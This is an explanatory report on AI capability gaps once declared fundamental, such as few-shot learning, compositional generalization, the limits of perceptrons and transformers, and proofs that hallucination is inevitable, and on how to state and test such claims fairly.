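# AI capability gaps once called fundamental: which closed, which remain, and what the record predicts

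## What it means to call a gap in AI fundamental

A capability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is something people can do that the AI systems of a given date can't do, or do much worse. Most gaps look likely to close with enough time and money, but a few have seemed to researchers to show that the whole approach is missing something. To call a gap fundamental is to claim in print that closing it will take a new kind of system, and that more computing power, more data or better engineering won't be enough.

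Critics have made declarations like this for nearly as long as neural networks have existed. Some of the abilities they singled out a decade ago are now in everyday products, but at least one is still missing after thirteen years. People cite this record both for and against the view that AI will soon transform the economy.

### Networks, language models and tests

Almost all the declarations concern neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units arranged in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words. Each unit combines what it receives from the layer before and passes on a result, and the last layer gives an answer such as "cat". Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine almost everything a network can do. They start out random. Training repeatedly feeds in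 an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Learning is called "deep" when the network has layers between input and output. The network that started the current boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was trained on about a million labelled pictures from about a thousand categories, according to *Deep Learning* by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018).

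A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. The training text needs no human labels because it already contains the correct next token. Given some text, called the prompt, the model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the network compares each token with others through a mechanism called attention. After this training on text, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the head of the AI company Anthropic says that training takes trillions of tokens, far more than any person hears or reads, while a prompt can run to about a million.

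Scaling means training the same kind of model with more computation, data and parameters. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems. A system can pass a benchmark as written but fail when someone changes the names or adds an irrelevant detail. So a gap is closed only when systems pass the ordinary tests, altered versions of them, and tests in real use. It is partly closed when they pass some of these, and open when the original criticism still holds.

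### Three lists of missing pieces

The first list came from four cognitive scientists in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). They distinguished learning patterns that predict an answer from building a model of how the world works and using it to explain, imagine and plan. They thought deep learning was very good at the first and that people mostly do the second. The ingredients they found missing were an infant's grasp of physics (objects persist, and solid things don't pass through each other), a grasp of other people's goals and beliefs, causal models, the ability to build new concepts out of old parts, and "learning-to-learn", or using earlier learning to speed up the next task.

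The article's best evidence was Frostbite, an old video game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network had learned 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score, and it matched or beat a professional player on 29 of them. On Frostbite it reached less than 10% of the professional's score after the equivalent of 924 hours of play, while the professional had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 83% and then 96% but still needed an enormous amount of practice, and after two hours one of them was barely better than random button-pressing. Two of the researchers who wrote the article watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing on purpose, beating a friend by just a little, or touching every floe exactly once. The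 network could not do this without retraining.

Lake and colleagues anticipated the objection that this comparison is unfair because the human has years of experience with objects and games and the network has none. They agreed, since their point was that people never start from scratch. They were agnostic about where the ingredients come from, and said that future networks might learn them instead of having them built in. Their claim was therefore milder than readers often remember. They held that human-like machines would "have to reach beyond current engineering trends", which leaves room for a network that learns the ingredients from broader training data.

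In January 2018 Marcus published ten limits of deep learning.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word at once |
| Learns shallowly, transfers poorly | A network trained on the game Breakout fails when the paddle sits at a different height |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Networks of the day failed on new combinations of familiar parts |
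| Struggles with open-ended inference | Who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave", and who in "John promised to leave Mary"? |
| Is opaque | Millions of parameters, none with a label a person can read |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | A network that predicts whether block towers fall starts with no physics |
| Cannot inherently tell cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together |
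| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
| Cannot be fully trusted | Lightly defaced stop signs pass for speed limit signs |
| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees about behaviour on new data, of the kind aircraft designers rely on |

Two of these are not capability gaps, because a system could do everything a person does and still be opaque and hard to engineer with. Nine of the ten headings also include the words "thus far", so Marcus was mostly describing the technology of 2018 rather than permanent limits.

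Marcus went further in two places. On common sense, with questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, he wrote that "entirely different sorts of tools are needed, along with deep learning". He also traced many of the limits to a single cause, which he had first seen in experiments in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, but showed them only even numbers. They learned the examples and could copy other even numbers. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, they returned 14, or 1110, because the last digit had been zero in every training example. A person sees the rule "copy everything" after a few cases. The networks had learned something that matched the rule within the range of their training but failed outside it, and adding units or layers didn't help. Marcus argued that because deep learning had no general solution to this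 problem, the field had to look for different kinds of solutions.

That experiment cleanly demonstrates a real weakness, but it is harder to say how much it implies about much larger networks trained on most of the internet. If a system fails outside its training range, one way to cope is to widen the range until little of practical interest lies outside it. Marcus himself noted that with infinite data there might be little need for any other technique, though he didn't think we had anything close to that.

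Two years later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) set the goal of "robust" AI, which would apply what it knows systematically and reliably across a wide range of problems, as we expect an ordinary adult to. Marcus contrasted this with GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had released in 2019. Told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet collected them, and asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 continued "at my mom's house". Told that two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but wrong. Marcus called this kind of ability "pointillistic", meaning that it succeeds in many cases and fails in others that look just like them.

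Marcus made a stronger claim here. Larger training sets and better architectures had some value, he wrote, but "a more fundamental rethink is required". He wrote that systems that did not reason over detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Part of this is a bold prediction, but it applies only to systems that do not reason this way, and nobody can easily see whether a network of billions of weights contains an internal model. If a later system counts frogs correctly, a critic may conclude either that the prediction failed or that the system must have acquired such a model.

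### What past closures might predict

The systems that followed were mostly bigger transformers with more training, and several items on these lists stopped looking like obstacles. This history is the basis for an argument that people now often rely on in debates about the future of AI. The argument is that many of the gaps researchers called fundamental closed within a few years, without the new kind of system that critics had asked for, and that today's gaps look much like the old ones, so they will probably close on a similar schedule. If those gaps are all that separates present systems from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, then transformative AI may be near.

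Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) excerpts a long essay from June 2024 in which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that sceptics had been "quickly proven wrong" year after year and that "you should never bet against deep learning".

Amodei's version is more careful, and I think more persuasive for it, because it comes with a mechanism.

He argues that a few things matter, chiefly raw computation, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training and a goal the model can keep being trained toward, and that clever methods aimed at particular weaknesses matter little. He describes watching GPT-2 continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them, though nobody had trained it for that task. If one process closes many gaps as a by-product, past closures were not just luck. In Patel's interview he points to a history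 of supposed barriers "dissolving within the big blob of compute". Critics said models could handle syntax but not meaning, or could not reason, and then the models turned out to do mathematics and write code. He also concedes that "Some of them are real", citing the need for data and perhaps learning on the job.

The case against begins with the chance that the closed gaps were the easy ones. Training works best where data is plentiful and a computer can check the answer, and Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If the gaps still open are mostly of that sort, the speed at which the others closed is a poor guide to how fast these will close. Robotics may be one such gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that people need very little practice to do useful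 work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough and the learner is what's missing.

The sample is also skewed because people remember closed gaps more readily than open ones. A closed gap makes a good story, with a confident critic and a date when the criticism stopped being true. Marcus complained in 2018 that four years of active research had produced no robust defence against inputs designed to fool a network, but people rarely mention that still-open gap when they list the sceptics' failures.

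A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In September 2026 the heads of two companies declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard software for running the test and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are real, so whether the gap has closed depends on which set-up resembles the work in question. Success at work can lag even further behind. The deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus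 observed that AI had not replaced a single one.

Patel has a further objection, which would hold even if every gap on the old lists had closed. He wrote in December 2025 that general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning had each looked like the last big obstacle to AGI, but that solving each one revealed another problem, and AI still could not do most office work. In June 2025, he had called language models' inability to improve over time the way a person does "the fundamental problem" (Patel, 2025), and he expected that solving it would reveal further problems too. A good record of closures may therefore support a forecast that a particular gap will close, while providing very little evidence about how many unnamed gaps lie behind it.

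That reply risks making a critic impossible to prove wrong, since he can always name another gap. Patel grants that complaints about moving goalposts are often fair, but he thinks some movement is justified. Models have come close to what he would once have called AGI, and in many ways passed it, yet the companies that make them are not earning trillions, so he concludes that his old definition was too narrow. Revising a definition after a surprise like that seems reasonable. The definition he now suggests, AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs, can at least be tested.

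Much of this dispute turns on things one can look up: what the critics claimed, when, and what happened on which tests. Seven gaps supply the evidence here, ordered roughly from those that have closed to those that have not:

1. few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples
2. common sense
3. multistep reasoning
4. the use of long texts
5. the combination of sight with language
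6. resistance to inputs designed to fool a model
7. factual and task reliability

To judge fairly a claim that a gap is fundamental, we have to state it in a form that evidence could contradict. If the claim rests on a proof of impossibility, as with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, the proof has to cover the systems people actually build. After the cases, this report turns to forecasts and bets that people made in advance, then calculates a base rate for how often and how fast such gaps have closed, counting those still open. It uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it has already lasted, as a rough check on that rate. Finally, it applies the rate to the gap that Patel named, learning after deployment.

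## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Anyone testing a declared gap should first write down who made the claim, when, in what words, about which class of systems, and what result would refute it. Critics rarely say what would refute their claim, so whoever keeps the record has to work it out from the critic's wording before looking at any results. Marcus's claim that systems without internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2" has an author, a year and a class of systems, but no test that those systems would have to fail.

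Whether a system's success refutes a claim depends on the class of systems the claim covers. "Transformers", "language models" and "models trained only on text" are different classes. If the claim is that models trained only on text can't do a task, a chatbot that does the task doesn't refute it if the chatbot was also trained on images, as most now are.

### Four claims that sound alike

A critic who writes that AI can't do something may mean that the current design can never do it, that making the system bigger won't be enough, that success is many years off, or that systems fail at it too often to be useful.

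| Claim | What refutes it | What leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible for this design | One system of that design that does the task | Success by a different design |
| Not reachable by scaling alone | Success by a bigger model with the same kind of training | Success after a new training method, or with a tool |
| Not soon | Success before a stated date | Success after that date |
| Not reliable | An error rate below a stated limit | Any number of impressive single successes |

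One person can hold several of these at once. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a claim of impossibility in 2022 when he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence" (quoted in Marcus's *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*). In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*, he described learning predictive models of the world as the big challenge "for the next decade", which is closer to a claim about timing. A breakthrough in video prediction could overturn that claim without affecting the one about language.

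People also shift from one claim to another within a single argument. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander reads Marcus's case for internal world models as starting with a claim about reliability, that models make mistakes no human would, and ending with a claim about scaling, that bigger models will stay deficient until someone adds the missing skill. The shift assumes that such mistakes won't become rare as models grow. That may be true, but a list of mistakes from a single date can't settle it.

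### Which test, and by what route

The verdict also depends on which of the three tests one uses (benchmark, altered questions or real use) and on how the gap closed. A developer can close a gap in at least four ways: by scaling up the same kind of model, training it by a new method, replacing the design, or giving the model an outside tool such as a calculator or a search engine.

In an invented example, a model scores 95% on published arithmetic problems, 70% when someone changes the names and adds an irrelevant sentence, and 95% on the altered problems when it can write and run code. The gap has closed on the published problems but only partly on the altered ones, unless the code counts as part of the system. If the developer achieved this with a new training method on an ordinary transformer, then "impossible for transformers" is false, "not by scaling alone" still stands, and "not reliable"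 depends on how many errors the user can tolerate. An accountant who wants correct sums may not care how the model improved, but a forecaster should, because companies can budget for more scaling years ahead, while nobody can schedule the invention of a new method.

The choice of questions can also reverse a verdict. In *My Bet*, Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He tried each prompt's exact wording and then a similar new example, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones by hand, which is a sensible altered-item test. But *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) points out that Alexander retested only examples that GPT-3 had got wrong in 2020. On that paper's wider set of prompts, GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of 157 tests in 2020 (45%) and on 40 of 80 in 2022 (50%). Some earlier successes had become failures. In 2020 the model correctly counted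 seven frogs on a log, but in 2022 it answered five.

Retesting a model only on the questions it failed can show improvement where there is none. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, it will get about half of its earlier failures right on a retest without having improved. A fair retest also includes the questions it got right the first time.

### Measuring what a test demands

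Even a fair retest doesn't measure how much of an ability its questions require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. Its method, ADeLe, places questions and models on the same scales.

"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" presents 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question on one kind of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, a question about where Sally will look for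 a marble that Anne has moved may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters on a sample. The researchers ran 15 language models on all the questions and fitted a curve for each model and each ability, as follows:

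1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one under study, so that a model which fails probably failed for that reason.
2. Compute the share of correct answers at each level of demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which falls from near-certain success on easy questions toward zero on very hard ones. In its usual form, the chance of success at demand *d* is 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))), where *k* sets how steeply the curve falls.
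4. Read off *a*, the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. That is its ability score.

News about closing gaps usually reports benchmark percentages, which depend on the mix of questions as well as the model. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Making 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%. The ability score would stay at 4.3, because the model would still answer the same share of questions correctly at each difficulty level.

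This largely explains why researchers could report, within months of each other, both that language models can reason and that they can't. Zhou and colleagues follow one fairly small reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. It scored near the ceiling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The GSM8K problems sit at the low end of the reasoning scales, the easy olympiad problems mostly at level 3, and the hard ones mostly at level 4. The model's ability lay close to the step between levels 3 and 4, where its curve was steepest. Much weaker or much stronger models could lose fewer than 10 percentage points between the same two halves.

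The steepness matters for estimating when a gap closed, because a sudden jump on one test is weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability. Even if successive models improve smoothly, their scores will rise sharply on any benchmark whose questions are mostly near the models' current level, then level off once the models can answer them.

The profiles also provide evidence about how gaps close. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while logical reasoning, abstraction and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds improved most in reasoning models. Extra size added little between the two largest models of a family. So the claim "not by scaling alone" may be true of one ability and false of another, even within the same set of models.

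Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by using them to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They measured how often the predictor ranked a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the 15 models, this score averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on whole benchmarks the predictor had never seen. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the ranking score rather than accuracy, since GPT-4o's score in the paper is 0.88, falling to 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. The predictor still did well, and it beat the alternatives the researchers tried on unfamiliar material.

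The battery has few questions at level 5, so ability scores above that level are extrapolations, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much stronger models have appeared since they built it. They conclude that AI can reason "but only up to a point", and that their method can locate that point. The method can't show whether getting past it will take a bigger model or a new kind of system. It therefore improves on asking whether AI can reason, but doesn't settle the dispute about fundamental gaps.

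### How a gap can seem to close when it hasn't

Leakage is the simplest way for a model to score well without the ability being tested. Someone publishes a benchmark on the web, other sites copy it with the answers, and developers collect those pages as training text. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. New or altered questions expose this, because memory of the original no longer helps. Zhou and colleagues address leakage by rating how unusual a question is, which estimates how likely it is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online.

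A model with web access can produce the same illusion even if no answers leaked into its training data. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the answers were already online and the model had retrieved them. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it is a different ability from solving open problems. The error was in how the claim was checked, and it provides little evidence about what later models can prove.

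Some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. Developers often cite GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, as evidence of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that its difficulty comes mainly from the knowledge it requires, and that the harder "Diamond" subset demands slightly less reasoning than the full set. A model could go from a failing score on GPQA to an excellent one by learning more chemistry. The multiple-choice format makes this worse, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

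The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what they do measure, and scored the overlap. SciBench scored highest, at 40%. Nine scored zero, including one called "Reasoning". That result is hard to dismiss, even though the criterion is strict and gives a benchmark no credit for an ability if its questions cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

A badly designed test can also make a gap appear open after it has closed. If a test counts an exercise of ten sums as correct only when all ten are right, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the exercises, although ten sums need no more mathematical ability than one. Zhou and colleagues think that requiring many correct steps in this way explains much of a well-known 2025 result in which reasoning models failed on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

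### LeCun's table

In 2022 LeCun also made a claim narrow enough to check. He said that no model trained only on text would learn that pushing a table also moves the object sitting on it, because this is too obvious for anyone to write down.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Who and when | Yann LeCun, 2022 |
| Claim | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a pushed table moves with it |
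| Class of systems | Models of any size trained on text alone |
| Kind of claim | Impossible for this kind of training |
| Refuting result | A text-only model answers correctly, including on unpublished variations |
| Would not refute it | Success by a model that also trained on images or video |

Chatbots now answer the plain question correctly, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. First, people have transcribed and quoted LeCun's example for years, so later models may have read the answer. A better test would vary the physics, for instance by asking about a ball on the table, or a plate on a tablecloth that someone yanks away. Second, many of the models that pass were also trained on images.

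The second problem has come up in a very similar case. *It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation, argued that GPT-3 could not judge what people can do with objects, such as fanning a flame with a paper map, because it had no body. GPT-4 answered all three of the researchers' questions correctly, but they noted that this might be because OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text. They also couldn't repeat their original analysis, which relied on the probabilities a model assigns to words, because GPT-4 didn't reveal them. Three correct answers from a model also trained on images can't refute a claim about models trained on text alone. Zhou and colleagues' questions are all in text, and one of their rubrics covers physical interactions between objects, but most of the benchmarks they collected don't require any understanding of those interactions.

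Even so, LeCun's narrow claim was probably wrong, because its premise was weak. People may seldom write that objects move with the tables they sit on, but they often write about knocked tables, spilled coffee, and waiters carrying glasses on trays. A model trained to predict such passages gets plenty of indirect evidence that they do.

LeCun has kept to the broader position. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun argues that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in as much data by sight as the biggest language models get from text, and that "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". Even a thousand correct answers about a table wouldn't refute this, because the claim is about human-level intelligence, and LeCun names no test for that there.

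In the 2022 interview, LeCun described common sense as the ability to foresee what will happen and act on it. A learner driver, for example, knows without trying it that turning the wheel beside a cliff would be a bad idea. This suggests testing a system's performance in use, in a car or a robot, and treating the right sentence about a table as only a first step. LeCun still called training neural networks to fill in missing pieces "our best shot" and wanted to extend it to video, though he said nobody yet knew how to represent the endless ways a scene might continue. Part of his complaint was therefore about data, which developers could fix by adding images and video, and only the other part, about a missing method, is a claim that the gap is fundamental.

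## Checking whether a proof of impossibility applies

Even when a critic has a proof that a kind of system can never do something, testing is still worthwhile, because the proof is about a mathematical object. The system people use may differ from that object in the number of layers, in whether it can write down intermediate results, or in what counts as a failure. One can check whether the proof applies by listing its assumptions and then looking for the smallest change to the system that makes one of them false. If that change is easy, engineers will probably make it.

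### One linear unit and exclusive-or

The standard example is Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. The simplest perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron with two inputs has weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t*.

| Inputs | Output needed | What this requires |
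|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle rows gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy every row, so training can't find any that do.

Three units in two layers are enough, though. One unit outputs 1 when the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and a second outputs 1 when they add up to more than 1.5. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. With inputs 1 and 0, only the first unit is on, so the answer is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, both are on and their outputs cancel, so the answer is 0.

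Minsky and Papert's theorems went well beyond exclusive-or. They studied perceptrons in which a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to part of an image, feeds one linear unit. They proved that such a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of 1s among *n* inputs is odd, only if at least one detector is connected to every input. Suppose each detector is connected to at most *k* inputs. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so we can average the linear unit's weighted sum over all orderings, which gives a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of 1s. This polynomial has to be above the threshold for odd counts and below it for even ones, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as the count goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

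The book did not prove anything comparable about networks whose earlier layers also learn. Minsky and Papert wrote only that they suspected the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called for research to settle the matter. Many readers took the book's criticism to apply to neural networks in general. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error, and networks trained this way learned exclusive-or. Researchers could already have written down the two-layer solution in 1969, but a practical way of training such networks took another 17 years to catch on. A known way around an impossibility proof shows that a gap can close, but gives very little indication of when it will.

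### New combinations of familiar parts

An argument in principle is harder to check than a theorem because nobody has written out its assumptions. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Their explanation was that thoughts have parts, which the mind combines by rules. They argued that a neural network could use a separate unit for each thought, and nothing in the design would ensure that a network with one also had the other. A network that reliably had both thoughts in such pairs might be implementing a system of symbols and rules.

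That last step makes the argument very hard to refute by experiment, since its defenders can count any successful network as an implementation of a symbol system. The argument also establishes less than people often think, because training might still produce systematic behaviour in a design that doesn't guarantee it.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a test to address the dispute. Their SCAN benchmark has about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. When they trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands, the networks got over 99% of the rest right. In another test, they trained the networks on "jump" only on its own, along with the full combinations of the other verbs. The best network got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right, whereas a person who knows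 what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can understand "jump twice" without further teaching.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni answered their own challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used an ordinary transformer but trained it differently, on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It could succeed only by learning a word from a few examples and using it in new combinations. After this training, it handled nearly all the "jump" commands and roughly matched people on an invented language, where they got about 80% right. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in training.

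So a standard network can combine familiar parts systematically, at least in this setting, without built-in symbols. A defender of the 1988 argument can reply that the network was trained specifically on this skill, and that its design alone still doesn't guarantee the skill. I think both points are right, but only a claim about what networks can't learn would help with forecasting, and that claim failed.

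### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Parity comes up again with transformers. A transformer applies the same number of layers to each token however long the prompt is, which limits what it can compute in one pass. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can't solve problems outside a class called TC0. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

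Merrill and Sabharwal's bound does not rule out parity, though people sometimes cite it as an example of something the bound excludes. Parity is in TC0, because the two-layer network above extends to *n* inputs. The extended network has *n* units, where the first is on when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on. It adds their outputs with alternating plus and minus signs, so the total is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even.

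The theorems that do exclude parity assume "hard" attention, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven such theories with what trained transformers do. Theories with hard attention also imply that transformers can't tell which of two symbols is more common in a string, but small transformers learned to do this, even on strings longer than those in training.

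The small transformers did fail on parity, but they couldn't even fit their training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that training fails to find a solution, rather than that none exists. Across the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy. That makes sense, because a task may count as easy when someone has built a solution by hand, or merely when no theorem rules one out, and neither means that training will find a solution. A correct prediction of failure can also have the wrong explanation, as with parity, and one needs the right explanation to judge whether a new training method would help.

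A simpler way around the limit is to let the model write out its steps. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it can write the parity so far after each digit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step is just an exclusive-or of the last written digit and the next input digit. The TC0 bound still applies to each pass, but the model now gets one pass for each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that, under suitable assumptions, a transformer allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Reasoning models already write out steps this way, so a bound on a single pass is a poor guide to what they can compute.

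The bound probably does rule out one-pass solutions to tasks like following five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. This depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 is smaller than a neighbouring class. All of these results also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a deep enough transformer could still follow the cups through any given number of swaps.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

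A language model hallucinates when it states something false or invented as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used the theory of computation to argue that no model can avoid this entirely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), by Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, restates the argument, adds several theorems, and concludes that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible.

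The paper's first theorem uses a technique called diagonalization. The proof lists all the models in some order, and all the possible questions. It then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on down the list. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. In reality, the capital of France doesn't depend on any model's answer. The theorem therefore shows that, for any list of models, some possible set of correct answers would make them all wrong somewhere. This is much weaker than showing that every model must get the actual answers wrong. The correct answers constructed in the proof are computable, so a program that isn't on the list gets them all right. If that program is added to the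 list, the proof constructs a different set of correct answers.

A second theorem states that each model can be made to err on infinitely many questions. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof contains a mistake. For question *k*, it picks the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so the construction guarantees only one error per model. Picking models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix the proof, because every model would then be picked infinitely often.

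The third theorem concerns a real question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes on this task, because if it made only finitely many, someone could add a table of corrections and obtain the program Turing ruled out. The argument is sound, but it applies to all software and assumes that the model has to answer yes or no. A system could avoid false answers by running the program for an hour, then answering "it stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably treat a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but an incomplete answer leaves the user much better off than a false one.

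Other impossibility results are closer to what users run into. A model of finite size can't store unlimited information, and it can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from other facts, so it can recall one only if the fact was in its training data. Here too the model can avoid the error, by looking the birthday up or declining to answer. None of the theorems implies a particular rate of error on questions people actually ask. They would hold equally for a model that is wrong once in ten answers and one that is wrong once in a trillion, so the error rate has to be measured.

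### When the premise of a proof turns out to be false

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) argues that if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can give the same output in far fewer than *n*² steps for *n* tokens.

This hypothesis is about satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of clauses such as "*x* or not *y*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In *k*-SAT each clause has at most *k* parts. Trying every choice for *v* variables takes about 2^*v* steps. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cv*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The strong version (SETH) holds that as *k* grows, no method does substantially better than the full 2^*v*. The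 argument from SETH to attention can go in two steps:

1. Split the variables into two halves. For each way of filling in one half, write a row of digits with a 1 for every clause that this half leaves unsatisfied. Two half-choices together solve the problem exactly when no position has a 1 in both rows, in which case the rows are called orthogonal. Each half has 2^(*v*/2) rows, so comparing all pairs takes about 2^*v* steps. A much faster way to find an orthogonal pair would solve SAT faster than SETH allows.
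2. Now use attention to find the pair. Take one list of rows as the queries and the other, with its 0s and 1s swapped, as the keys. A query's score with a key is then the number of 1s in the query minus its overlap with the original row, so it reaches the maximum only for an orthogonal pair. After scaling up the scores, attention gives nearly all the weight to the best key, and the output reveals the best score. Much faster attention would therefore find orthogonal pairs much faster too.

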